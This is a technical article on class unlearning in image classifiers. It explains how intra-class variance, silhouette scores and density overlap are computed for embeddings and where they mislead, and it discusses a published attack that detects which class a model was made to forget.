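# Measuring what class unlearning leaves in embedding space: intra-class variance, silhouette scores and overlap

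## Class unlearning and the argument from a surviving cluster

Class unlearning means changing a trained classifier so that it behaves as if one class had never been in its training data. In a face-recognition system, each person may be a class, and a person may ask the operator to remove theirs. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) lists other uses, including defending against backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data), repairing a model after data poisoning and removing bias. Much of the research cites the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the deletion of their personal data.

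The forgotten class is the class to be removed, and its examples form the forget set. The other classes are the retained classes, and their examples form the retain set. The original model was trained on both sets.

### The retrained model as reference

The surest way to remove a class is to discard the original model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set. The retrained model has learned nothing from the forget set, but retraining is slow. In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) retrained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, without one class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. This took about 155 minutes, while a simple approximate method, which alters the original model instead of replacing it, took about 3 minutes. For the larger ResNet-50 and the thousand-class ImageNet-1K, retraining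 without five classes took about 44 hours and the approximate method took about 200 minutes. Researchers call the result of an approximate method the unlearned model and judge it by how closely it resembles the retrained model.

Why the retrained model should be the standard is clearest in an early definition. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, observe that one can guess some facts about deleted data without ever having seen it. If the remaining images show faces, the deleted ones probably show faces with two eyes. Forgetting therefore concerns only the *additional* information that a model's weights give away, beyond what the retain set already implies. Let $D$ be the full training data, $D_r$ the retain set, $w$ the weights, and $f$ anything an attacker might compute from the weights. A procedure $S$ that alters the weights has forgotten the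 forget set, as far as $f$ can tell, if some other procedure $S_0$, which does not depend on the forget set, satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w))\mid D)\;\|\;P(f(S_0(w))\mid D_r)\big)=0.$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. For it to be zero here, the attacker's readings from the altered model must follow the same distribution as readings from a model that never had the data. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, so two runs on the same data from different random starts end with different weights.

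### Embeddings, and why zero accuracy proves little

A deep image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is nearly the whole network, turns an image into an embedding $z$, a list of numbers (512 in a standard ResNet-18). The final classifier is a single linear layer with a weight vector $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each class $k$. It computes the score $w_k\cdot z+b_k$ for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

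Four approximate methods recur in the experiments:

- Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set alone, in the hope that the network will lose a class it no longer sees.
- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so that each step increases the model's error there.
- Random labelling gives each image in the forget set a wrong label drawn at random and trains on those labels, usually alongside the correctly labelled retain set.
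- SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, applies random labelling to only some of the weights. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, select the weights to which the loss on the forget set is most sensitive. Their usual threshold is the median, so half the weights stay as they were.

Any of these can lower accuracy on the forgotten class, often to zero, but a change to either the feature extractor or the final layer can produce that result. For example, subtracting a million from the forgotten class's constant $b_k$ stops the model from ever predicting that class and leaves the feature extractor unchanged. Golatkar and colleagues raised this concern about a digit recogniser with the output for "9" deleted, and later researchers unlearned whole classes by adjusting the final layer alone. The retrained model also scores zero on the forgotten class, but that is because it never learned to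 predict it.

Matching the retrained model's outputs more closely does not close the gap. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that a model can agree with the retrained model's output on every image in the dataset and still have differently distributed embeddings. A small calculation makes this plausible. Double every embedding and halve every weight vector, and all the scores stay the same, although every distance between embeddings has doubled. (The same calculation is a warning about any measure that depends on raw distances, since it can change while the classifier's behaviour does not.)

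To find out what information the embeddings still hold, researchers often use a linear probe. They freeze the feature extractor, train a new linear classifier on its embeddings, and measure how well it separates the classes. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the probe and compared it to a thermometer, because it measures the network without changing it. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning by training the probe on the full dataset, including the forget set, and then measuring its accuracy on the forgotten class.

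A probe can score well on features that don't come from training on the class. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits, and the error fell from 8% to 2% as the digits passed through its randomly weighted layers. A probe score therefore means little unless it is compared with a reference model's score.

### Neural collapse

There is a known reason to expect a class to leave a visible shape among the embeddings. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the network has stopped making errors on its training images. In this late phase the loss still falls, and the embeddings settle into a regular pattern. They named the process neural collapse and described four parts of it:

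- The embeddings of each class contract around their mean.
- The class means, taken relative to the overall mean, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as they can all be at once. With ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/9.
- Each class's weight vector in the final classifier lines up with that class's mean.
- The network's decision comes down to picking the class whose mean lies nearest.

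The contraction matters most here. In symbols, if $h_{i,c}$ is the embedding of image $i$ in class $c$ and $\mu_c$ is the mean for that class, the within-class covariance

$$\Sigma_W=\mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

shrinks towards zero. The diagonal entries of this matrix add up to the mean squared distance of embeddings from their class mean. That quantity is the intra-class variance, averaged over the classes.

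Papyan and colleagues found the pattern in the training images of seven datasets, using three families of networks trained for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the data). However, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not occur on test images for a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Unlearning studies therefore need to state which images they measure. Training the original model pulls its embeddings of the forget set together, but its embeddings of new images from the same class may be more spread out.

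### The argument

The argument from a surviving cluster extends the idea of neural collapse from the original model to the unlearned one. Jeon and colleagues make the argument with t-SNE plots, which lay out high-dimensional points on a plane. They take the scattered points of the forgotten class in the retrained model as what real forgetting looks like, and a tight cluster in an unlearned model as a sign that the model can still recognise the class. Because t-SNE keeps neighbours together but distorts distances and densities, later work adds numerical measures to the plots. Intra-class variance measures the spread of the group, the silhouette score compares each point's distance to its own class with its distance to the nearest other class, and overlap measures how far the estimated densities of two groups coincide.

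Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training on a class makes its embeddings compact and separates them from those of other classes.
2. A model that never trained on the class represents the same images differently, with more spread or more mixing with the retained classes.
3. If the unlearned model still differs from the retrained model in these respects, the difference comes from the original training on the class.
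4. So knowledge of the class remains in the unlearned model, and someone could use it.

Neural collapse supports premise 1, at least for training images in networks trained for a long time. *DISCERN* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method that works without the retain set, tests the premise more broadly by comparing the cohesion and separation of embeddings before and after unlearning in four network architectures.

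Premise 2 is open to doubt. A network trained on trucks, ships and cats has learned features for wheels, metal and fur, and it may group images of cars fairly tightly without ever having trained on one. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) record which retained class a retrained model assigns to images of a class it never trained on. Gao and colleagues probe one layer further in, on the retrained model as well as the unlearned ones.

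Premise 3 is a claim about causes, but a difference can come from chance as well as from training on the class. Yong and colleagues therefore retrain ten models from different random seeds and test whether an unlearned model falls outside the range of differences among the ten.

The unlearning procedure can also leave its own trace in the model. Golatkar and colleagues found that after random labelling, the model's outputs on the forgotten images clustered near pure guessing, unlike those of a retrained model. They call this a Streisand effect, because the attempt to hide the images made them more noticeable. A measurement that only detects a difference from the retrained model will count this trace of the procedure as a residue of the class.

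Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, hold more of the procedure fixed. They run several versions of random labelling from the same original model, with the same loss and amount of computation, and vary only which weights may change. For comparison they add a retrained model, which they call "Gold", and an untrained network, which shows how much of any apparent knowledge comes from the images and the architecture alone.

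### What "knowledge remains" can mean

Premise 4 moves from a shape among the embeddings to knowledge, and researchers use that word for at least three different things.

In the strictest sense, saying that unlearning left something behind means that the unlearned model differs from a retrained one, whether or not the difference is useful to anyone. This sense is the closest to Golatkar and colleagues' definition, and Jeon and colleagues call the absence of such a difference "strong unlearning". Variance, silhouette scores and overlap can show the difference directly, but only if someone has also computed them for a retrained model.

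Saying that a class survives unlearning can also mean that someone can recover it. A linear probe tests this, as does prototype recovery, in which Habbati and colleagues build a class centroid from as few as five examples and recognise the class by distance to it. A third test retrains the model briefly and measures how quickly the class returns. All three use real images of the forgotten class, so the test itself may teach the class again.

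Dehghani and colleagues designed their audit around this problem. They generate artificial embeddings, relabel the ones the model is least sure about as the forgotten class, and update only the final classifier. Relearning succeeds if accuracy on the forgotten class rises by at least a set amount while accuracy on the retained classes falls by no more than a second set amount. They say that success does not prove the model memorised its training images, since good general features could produce the same result. They therefore run the audit on a retrained model as well and report how far the unlearned model's result exceeds the retrained model's.

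In the remaining sense, an outsider can tell that the model once trained on the class. This is a form of membership inference, which tries to determine whether given data was used in training. The usual attack targets single images and exploits the tendency of overfitted models to respond differently to images they have seen. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues define the version for whole classes as a game. A challenger prepares one model that has unlearned a class and another retrained without it, then gives the adversary one of them at random, along with the name of the class. The adversary wins by correctly saying whether that model ever trained on the class. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the attacker one unlearned model and several classes the model does not recognise, and the attacker must find the class that the model was made to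 forget.

These senses do not always coincide in practice. A probe may recover the class from a retrained model through general features alone, even though that model is the reference. An unlearning method may scramble the embeddings until no probe can find the class, but the scrambling may reveal the deletion to an outsider.

Researchers also disagree about which sense matters. Gao and colleagues set membership inference aside as irrelevant to forgetting a class, because they want to know whether the knowledge can be retrieved. Xiao and colleagues treat detection as the harm, because a deletion request is supposed to protect the person who made it. Their study is the most direct test of premise 4 in the detection sense. They compute variance, silhouette and overlap for a range of unlearning methods and compare the results with how often their attack succeeds.

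## How variance, silhouette and overlap are computed

All three measures use the same data. A researcher passes images of the forgotten class, and usually of the retained classes, through the network and records each image's embedding. The true labels group the embeddings, so no clustering algorithm is needed. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the embeddings of the forgotten class, and let $\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert$ be the Euclidean distance between two of them.

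### Intra-class variance

The centroid $\bar z$ is the average of the embeddings. The intra-class variance is the mean squared distance to it:

$$V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2.$$

A small $V$ means a compact group, and Xiao and colleagues treat a variance far below the retrained model's as a sign of residue.

The variance formula uses only the forgotten class, so the result is the same whether that class sits alone in an empty region or among the trucks. Squaring the distances also gives stray points a lot of weight. If 99 of 100 embeddings coincide and the last one lies 100 units away, the variance is 99, but without the stray image it would be zero. A class that splits into two tight clumps, half among the trucks and half among the ships, also has a high variance. A high variance therefore doesn't guarantee that the images are scattered.

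### Silhouette score

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, invented this score to check the output of clustering algorithms, which always return the requested number of groups whether or not the data contain any. For a point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other points of its own cluster. Then take each other cluster in turn and average the distances from $i$ to all of that cluster's points. The smallest of these averages is $b(i)$. The silhouette of the point is

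$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}.$$

A silhouette score near 1 means that the point is much closer to its own cluster than to any other. A score of 0 means that it is equally far from its own cluster and the nearest other cluster, and a negative score means that it is closer to that other cluster. A point alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention.

Unlearning studies use the labelled classes as the clusters, and the silhouette score of the forgotten class is the mean of $s(i)$ over its images. Xiao and colleagues take a high score as a sign of residue, because it suggests that the network still groups the class's images together and separates them from other classes.

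Rousseeuw illustrated the intended use of silhouettes with political science students' ratings of how different twelve countries seemed to them. An algorithm sorted the countries into groups, and the average silhouette was 0.28 with two groups and 0.33 with three, so three fitted better. With two groups, India scored −0.04, which marked it as a borderline case. These scores all come from one fixed set of distances, whereas an unlearning study compares scores from different networks, each with its own distances.

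Rousseeuw recommends the silhouette score for compact, clearly separated clusters, and notes that average distances work best when the clusters are roughly spherical. A long, thin class has a large $a(i)$ even if no other class is near it. He also warns against trusting a high overall average. If seven points coincide and an eighth lies far away, putting the outlier in its own cluster gives an average of 0.88, because any group is compact relative to a sufficiently distant point. Similarly, if an unlearning method pushes the whole forgotten class far from every other class, the silhouette approaches 1, and the high score may reflect the method rather than the original training.

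### Overlap

The third measure treats each group of embeddings as a sample from a probability distribution. Let $f$ be the density of the forgotten class and $g$ the density of the group it is compared with. Their overlap is

$$\theta=\int\min\{f(z),g(z)\}\,dz=1-\tfrac12\int\lvert f(z)-g(z)\rvert\,dz.$$

Overlap is 0 if the two groups share no region and 1 if their distributions are identical. Xiao and colleagues take the measure from Anderson, Linton and Whang (2012), *Nonparametric estimation and inference about the overlap of two distributions*, and interpret a low value as a sign of residue. An earlier version of that article, *Nonparametric Estimation of a Polarization Measure* (2009), gives the example of the heights of American men and women in their twenties, which overlap by about 0.40.

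The overlap $\theta$ also determines the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve in telling the two groups apart. If an embedding is equally likely to come from either group, that rate is $\theta/2$, so with an overlap of 0.40 even the best classifier is wrong 20% of the time.

Nobody knows $f$ and $g$ exactly, so researchers estimate them from the embeddings. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every point and adds the bumps up:

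$$\hat f(z)=\frac{1}{n\,h^{d}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{z-z_i}{h}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $K$ is the shape of the bump, and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. The estimated overlap is the integral of the smaller of $\hat f$ and $\hat g$. In one or two dimensions a computer can evaluate it on a grid, but in 512 dimensions even ten steps along each axis would make $10^{512}$ grid points. Anderson and colleagues mention that one can instead average $\min\{1,\hat g(z_i)/\hat f(z_i)\}$ over the observed points $z_i$ of the forgotten class, which needs no grid.

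### A worked example

Suppose that embeddings have one dimension and that the only retained class has points at 6, 7 and 8. In the "apart" layout, the forgotten class has points at 0, 1 and 2. In the "inside" layout, its points are at 6.5, 7 and 7.5, in the middle of the retained class.

In the apart layout, the centroid of the forgotten points is 1, and their squared distances to it are 1, 0 and 1, so the variance is $2/3\approx0.67$. For the point at 0, the average distance to the other forgotten points is $a=(1+2)/2=1.5$, and the average distance to the retained points is $b=(6+7+8)/3=7$. Its silhouette is $(7-1.5)/7\approx0.79$. The points at 1 and 2 have silhouettes of 0.83 and 0.70, so the mean over the three points is 0.77.

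In the inside layout, the variance falls to 0.17. The outer two points each have $a=0.75$ and $b\approx0.83$, which gives a silhouette score of 0.10, and the middle point has a score of 0.25. The mean score is 0.15.

The simplest kernel for estimating the overlap is a flat box of width $h$ centred on each point. The table gives the overlap for three values of $h$.

| Measure | Apart: 0, 1, 2 | Inside: 6.5, 7, 7.5 |
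|---|---|---|
| Intra-class variance | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Silhouette score | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| Overlap, bandwidth 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Overlap, bandwidth 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Overlap, bandwidth 10 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

Moving the forgotten class from a position apart from the other classes to one inside another class lowers its variance, which counts as more residue. It also lowers the silhouette and raises the overlap, which both count as less residue. The measures disagree because variance depends on how tight the group is, while silhouette and overlap also depend on where it lies. This case is plausible because a retrained model may itself place all the cars close together among the trucks, and low variance would then be a result of proper forgetting.

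The bandwidth affects the overlap as much as the move does. With a bandwidth of 10, the apart layout has an overlap of 0.40, although a wide gap separates the two groups. With a bandwidth of 0.25, the inside layout has an overlap of only 0.33, because the narrow boxes of the two classes coincide at a single point. If a study reports an overlap without its bandwidth, readers can't compare it with another study's overlap.

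### Scale and normalised variance

Doubling every coordinate quadruples the variance, which rises from 0.67 to 2.67 in the apart layout. The silhouette stays at 0.77 because $a$ and $b$ both double and the factor cancels.

The true overlap doesn't change either, because stretching both densities in the same way preserves their shared area. The estimated overlap stays the same only if the bandwidth $h$ doubles too. If $h$ stays at 1, doubling the coordinates of the inside layout cuts its estimated overlap from 0.67 to 0.33. Researchers therefore have to choose the bandwidth relative to the spread of the data, as common rules of thumb do.

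Doubling every embedding quadruples the variance but need not change the network's predictions, so raw variances are hard to compare across networks. Dividing the variance by another quantity that grows with the square of the embeddings' scale gives a normalised variance, but the result depends on the choice of divisor.

One option is to divide $V$ by the total variance $T$, the mean squared distance of all embeddings, forgotten and retained, from their common centre. In the apart layout $T=9.67$, so $V/T=0.07$. In the inside layout $T=0.42$, so $V/T=0.40$. The normalised variance rises although the raw variance falls, because $T$ shrinks by a larger factor than $V$.

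Another option is to divide by the variance of the retained class, which is 0.67 in both layouts. The ratio is then 1.00 for the apart layout and 0.25 for the inside one, so it falls with the raw variance.

Both ratios stay the same when the embeddings are doubled in scale, but they would support opposite conclusions about the same move. Dividing by the total variance brings in the separation between classes, so that ratio tends to fall as the silhouette score rises. Dividing by the variance of the retained classes tests whether the forgotten class is still as compact as they are. The second ratio fits the argument from neural collapse better, since that argument is about compactness. A paper that reports "normalised variance" needs to name its divisor so that readers can tell which ratio it used. Neither ratio corrects for unlearning that stretches some directions of the space and not others.

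### Euclidean or cosine distance

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it ignores any difference in their lengths. In the one-dimensional example, the points at 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 all lie in the same direction from zero, so the cosine distance between any two of them is 0.

Scaling every embedding to length 1 has much the same effect. For two such vectors $u$ and $v$,

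$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2=2\,(1-\cos(u,v)),$$

so squared Euclidean distance becomes twice the cosine distance. The variance simplifies to $1-\lVert\bar z\rVert^2$ and always lies between 0 and 1. This is another kind of normalised variance, and it measures only how much the directions differ.

Whether to discard length depends on what unlearning did to the embeddings. If a method shrinks the forgotten embeddings towards zero, their Euclidean variance falls and they look compact. Scaling them to length 1 undoes the shrinkage, so small remaining differences in direction may make the same embeddings look scattered. Reporting results with and without scaling would show this difference. Cosine distance also removes differences in length between images, which dividing by one overall number cannot do.

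### Which layer and which images

Researchers usually measure the embedding just before the final classifier. Neural collapse is a finding about that layer, so it is the natural place to look for a compact class. An unlearning method may also have changed the network most there. Xiao and colleagues suspect that random labelling mainly affects weights near the output, in which case an earlier layer may still hold a clearer trace of the class. All three measures also differ between layers for unrelated reasons, such as the number of dimensions, so comparisons between the unlearned and retrained models must use the same layer in both.

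The comparison also depends on whether it uses training or test images of the forgotten class. The retrained model was trained on neither, but the unlearned model was originally trained on the training images and may retain some memory of them individually. A gap between the two models on training images can therefore combine memory of particular images with general knowledge of the class. Test images exclude the memory of particular images, so they are suited to testing whether the model still recognises the class. Training images allow a stricter test of whether the unlearned model differs at all from one that never had the data.

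### How many retained classes, and how they are grouped

For fixed embeddings, adding a retained class can never raise the silhouette of the forgotten one, because $b(i)$ is a minimum over the other classes and another candidate can only lower it or leave it unchanged. Adding a second retained class at 3, 4 and 5 to the apart layout lowers the forgotten points' mean silhouette from 0.77 to 0.51, even though those points haven't moved. Merging the two retained classes into one group raises it to 0.69, because $b(i)$ then averages over both near and distant points. A score from CIFAR-10, with nine retained classes, is therefore not comparable with one from CIFAR-100, which has ninety-nine.

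Grouping affects overlap even more. Suppose the forgotten class has merged completely with one of nine equally large retained classes that don't overlap with each other. Its overlap with that one class is 1. If the researcher pools the retained classes into a single density $g$, each contributes only a ninth of it, and the overlap drops to $1/9\approx0.11$. Averaging the nine separate overlaps also gives 0.11. Anyone who treated low overlap as a sign of residue would wrongly conclude that the forgotten class was still well separated, while its silhouette would be close to 0, which indicates little separation.

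### Density estimates in high dimension

Kernel density estimation needs enough points within a bandwidth of each location where it estimates density. If $n$ embeddings fill a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, roughly $nh^d$ of them fall in a cell of side $h$. For the 5,000 training images in a CIFAR-10 class and $h=0.5$, that is about 1,250 images per cell in two dimensions, but only about $4\times10^{-151}$ in 512 dimensions. The kernels around different points then hardly ever meet, so the estimated overlap between two samples is close to 0 even if both come from the same distribution. A bandwidth wide enough to make the kernels meet smooths out real differences between the samples.

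This is a worst case, since trained embeddings don't fill the space evenly. Under neural collapse, the means of ten classes differ in only nine directions. But even in a nine-dimensional cube, the same calculation gives about ten images per cell, and the forgotten class may have moved in directions outside those nine.

Anderson and colleagues show that the estimate is too low on average when the two true densities coincide over some region. Random errors in $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ don't cancel there, because the formula always takes the smaller of the two. The resulting bias is proportional to $n^{-1/2}h^{-d/2}$, which grows rapidly with the dimension $d$. In their simulations, the bias was large compared with the random variation, and it grew as the dimension rose from one to five. They derive a correction that removes much of the bias but makes the estimates somewhat more variable. They also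 report that bootstrap intervals, which express uncertainty by resampling the data, become unreliable as the overlap approaches 1.

With too few images for the dimension, the estimate understates overlap. Low overlap counts as residue, so this error alone can look like a trace of training. Computing the same estimate for the retrained model doesn't fully cancel the error, because the bias is greatest for whichever model mixes the classes most. If that is the retrained model, the estimate understates its overlap more than the unlearned model's, and the gap between them looks smaller than it is.

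Most researchers will therefore reduce the number of dimensions first. Xiao and colleagues use overlap to describe two-dimensional t-SNE plots, where density is easy to estimate but t-SNE has distorted the distances. Overlap measured after any such reduction describes only the reduced space, and classes that coincide there may still be separate in the full space.

### Criticism from single-cell genomics

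Biologists have much more experience than unlearning researchers with silhouette as a benchmark. In single-cell studies, they measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and turn the results into embeddings. Data from different laboratories also have technical differences, called batch effects, which integration methods try to remove while keeping cell types distinct. Many studies score the result by silhouette. A high score is good when they group the cells by type, but a score near zero is good when they group them by batch, because the batches should mix.

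Rautenstrauch and Ohler argued in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking* (2025) that the score is unreliable for both purposes. They found 66 publications in Nature Portfolio journals that used it to judge the mixing of batches. They object that these studies depart from Rousseeuw's design by taking the groups from outside labels instead of a clustering algorithm and by comparing scores across different embeddings. Both departures also apply to class unlearning.

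They first demonstrated the problems on simulated points in two dimensions, with cell-type scores rescaled so that 0.5 corresponds to a silhouette of 0:

- Three layouts that all kept the cell types well apart, and were equally good biologically, scored between 0.77 and 0.93. The differences came from the shape of the groups and the distance between them.
- Three very different layouts all scored 0.65. In one the cell types were simply similar, while in another strong batch effects had distorted the groups.
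- In a test of mixing, batches that formed separate groups of similar samples got 0.98 out of 1, the same as batches that mixed fully. Each batch had a close neighbour, and $b(i)$ takes no account of any cluster beyond the nearest.

They call the last problem the "nearest-cluster issue". It also appeared in real bone marrow data from two sites, where embeddings with stronger batch effects got better batch scores. In human breast tissue data, the batch score ranked the methods in reverse order, but the cell-type score ranked them as expected; the cell types were well separated and batch effects were small. On a large collection of lung cells, the batch score ranked the methods correctly, but their scores differed little. Silhouette can therefore rank methods correctly, but readers can't tell from the score alone when it has done so.

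Silhouette compares each point's own cluster with only the nearest other cluster, so a low score doesn't show that a forgotten class has mixed thoroughly with the rest. A forgotten car class may score near zero because it has merged with the trucks, or because its images are spread across all nine retained classes. Rautenstrauch and Ohler propose replacing $b(i)$ with the average distance to the points of all other clusters, and found that cosine distance made the new score better at telling methods apart. Their change suits batches, which should all mix with each other, but a forgotten class doesn't have to mix with every retained class. If a retrained model also places cars among the trucks, merging with that one class is the correct result.

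Their objection about cluster shape matters less here for classes the network is trained on. There is no biological reason for a cell type to form a round cluster, but neural collapse predicts compact, evenly spaced classes in a fully trained classifier. That prediction doesn't cover the forgotten class after unlearning, which may have any shape.

Wang, Leskovec and Regev (2025) warn against using such scores as a target. In *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands*, they trained a three-layer network that beat all leading methods on the existing metrics for cell embeddings but still distorted the biological structure. Tuning an unlearning method until its variance or silhouette matches a reference could cause the same problem.

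### Averaging over all classes

The silhouette can be averaged over the forgotten class alone or over every class, and this choice can change the sign of the result. In the inside layout, the mean is 0.15 for the forgotten points but −0.15 for all six points. The retained points have a mean of −0.44 because they are closer on average to the forgotten points among them than to each other.

*Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (Pathak and Das, 2026) links each embedding to its nearest neighbours and averages over those links to smooth out noise. It then averages the forgotten class's smoothed embeddings and scales the result to length 1, which gives a direction $g$. Next, it retrains the last part of the network to reduce $(z\cdot g)^2$, the squared component along $g$, for images in the forget set, while continuing ordinary training on the retain set.

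Pathak and Das tested the effect on a ResNet-18 that had to forget the airplanes of CIFAR-10. The silhouette score on test images fell from 0.3006 to 0.2459. They attribute the decline mainly to the erosion of the forgotten class, but the score is an average over all ten classes, so it can't show which of them caused the drop. Airplanes are a tenth of the test images, so their own average would have had to fall by 0.55, a drastic change, to account for the whole drop of 0.0547. Collateral damage to the nine retained classes would produce the same drop if they lost 0.06 each on average and the airplanes' average stayed the same.

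Two other clustering measures in the study also worsened, but they too cover all classes at once. After unlearning, the centroids of most retained classes were farther from the airplane centroid, with ships showing the largest increase, at 24.2%. Greater distance would normally raise a silhouette score, so the fall in the score probably comes from wider classes or from retained classes that moved closer to each other. A separate silhouette score for each class would have narrowed down the cause.

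The size of the change is also hard to interpret. A linear probe's accuracy on the airplanes fell from 95.12% to 10.15%, about the level of guessing among ten classes, while the overall silhouette lost less than a fifth of its value. Pathak and Das compare the silhouette only with its value before unlearning. They also compare the probe's accuracy with the results of three other unlearning methods, which left it between 14% and 27%, but they include no retrained model for either measure. If a probe can pick out airplanes from a retrained model's general features, a score of 10% is further from the retrained model's score than a higher one would be.

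## The Reminiscence Attack study: do the measures predict privacy leakage?

If variance, silhouette and overlap track how often the attack by Xiao and colleagues succeeds, that supports the last step of the argument, which is that the arrangement of the embeddings reveals knowledge someone could use.

### The experiment

The class-unlearning experiments used a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-20 and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its hundred classes merged into twenty broad ones, such as fruit and vegetables. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and relates the patches to each other. Each trial excluded five randomly chosen classes from training and used a sixth, also chosen at random, as the class to forget. The original CIFAR-20 model therefore learned 15 classes, and unlearning was supposed to leave 14.

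The five held-out classes are the best part of the design because they act as a control for the forgotten class. An unlearned model should recognise none of these six classes, but it once trained on the forgotten one. If good general features were enough to make unfamiliar images easy to group, images from the held-out classes would be easy to group too.

In the Reminiscence Attack, the attacker has the unlearned model and a small sample of images from each of the six classes. The sample is 3% of a class (about 75 images) on CIFAR-20 and 20% (about 100 images) on CIFAR-100. For each class, the attacker gives all the sampled images one label and fine-tunes the model to predict it. A second term in the loss keeps the model's outputs on other images close to what they were, so that the rest of the network changes little. The attacker counts the training steps until the model labels 75% of the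 sample correctly, up to a limit of 75 steps.

The best learning rate differs between unlearning methods, so the attacker repeats this at four rates and averages the counts $t_1,\dots,t_4$ into a score:

$$A=1-\frac{1}{4\cdot 75}\sum_{j=1}^{4}t_j.$$

Suppose one class needs 10, 5, 4 and 3 training steps and another needs 40, 20, 15 and 13. The first scores 0.93 and the second 0.71. The attacker labels every class that scores above some threshold as forgotten. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to the shape of the loss. They argue that unlearning leaves the model in a flat region beside a narrow minimum for the forgotten class, and that a few training steps return it to that minimum.

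The study reports balanced accuracy, the average of the attack's success rates on forgotten and on held-out classes. Plain accuracy would mislead, because an attacker who always answered "never trained on" would be right five times out of six. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

### How often the attack succeeded

The study covers ten existing approximate methods for class unlearning, plus a new method that Xiao and colleagues propose. An eleventh existing method appears only in experiments on forgetting single images. The table gives the class-unlearning results in percent, in order of attack accuracy on CIFAR-20.

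| Method | What it does | Accuracy left on the forgotten class, CIFAR-20 | Attack accuracy, CIFAR-20 | Attack accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Trains from scratch without the class | 0.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 |
| Orthogonal unlearning and replay | Turns embeddings away from their old directions, then fine-tunes | 0.00 | 52.28 | 50.68 |
| ℓ1-sparse unlearning | Fine-tunes with a penalty that pushes weights to zero | 0.00 | 63.34 | 62.67 |
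| SCRUB | Trains a copy to depart from the original model on the forget set only | 1.64 | 68.75 | 61.57 |
| Gradient ascent | Increases the error on the forget set | 0.00 | 71.03 | 60.22 |
| SFRon | Combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set and a choice of weights | 0.00 | 84.29 | 65.88 |
| RUM | Splits the forget set into similar subsets and unlearns each separately | 2.85 | 85.64 | 82.77 |
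| Fine-tuning | Continues training on the retain set | 0.74 | 86.99 | 86.32 |
| Influence unlearning | Estimates the forget set's effect on the weights and removes it | 94.95 | 89.02 | 89.24 |
| Boundary unlearning | Shifts the decision boundary around the class | 15.35 | 91.05 | 84.17 |
| SalUn | Applies random labelling to selected weights | 3.05 | 95.27 | 81.33 |
| Random labelling | Trains on wrong labels | 0.00 | 95.52 | 82.47 |

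After random labelling, the model classifies none of the forgotten images correctly, just as a retrained model would, yet the Reminiscence Attack almost always identifies the forgotten class. The two attacks that Xiao and colleagues tried for comparison, which use only the model's outputs, did much worse, at 50.00% and 61.40%. For SFRon, however, an output-based attack identified the forgotten class more often (89.02%) than the Reminiscence Attack did.

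The small differences in the table mean little. The design calls for 50 trials per experiment, but every CIFAR-20 hit rate reported at a 10% false-alarm rate is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 forgotten classes per method. If so, a different result on one class would change the balanced accuracy by about three points. The new method's 52.28% is therefore indistinguishable from guessing, and the order of the methods near the bottom of the table is largely chance.

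Plain fine-tuning gives the most informative result for the argument from a surviving cluster. It doesn't use the forget set, so unlike random labelling, it can't leave its own trace on that class. The attacker can still distinguish the forgotten class from five classes the model never saw, with about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-20 and 86% on CIFAR-100. The original training is the only plausible source of the difference. This is good evidence for the causal premise, and it doesn't depend on variance, silhouette or overlap.

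Some of the fast relearning may come from the model's memory of particular images rather than from knowledge of the class. The attacker's sample comes from the forget set, so the model was originally trained on those same images. Vision transformers overfit small datasets, and this one did so heavily. In the experiments on single images, a retrained transformer classified 99.99% of its training images correctly but only 69.16% of test images. Running the attack with test images of the forgotten class would separate memory of particular images from knowledge of the class.

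The final layer may also help the model relearn the forgotten class quickly. According to the pseudocode, the attacker trains every candidate class towards one "assigned unlearned label". If that label is the output the forgotten class had before unlearning, the old weight vector for that output may still point towards the class's embeddings. This effect can't be measured from embeddings alone.

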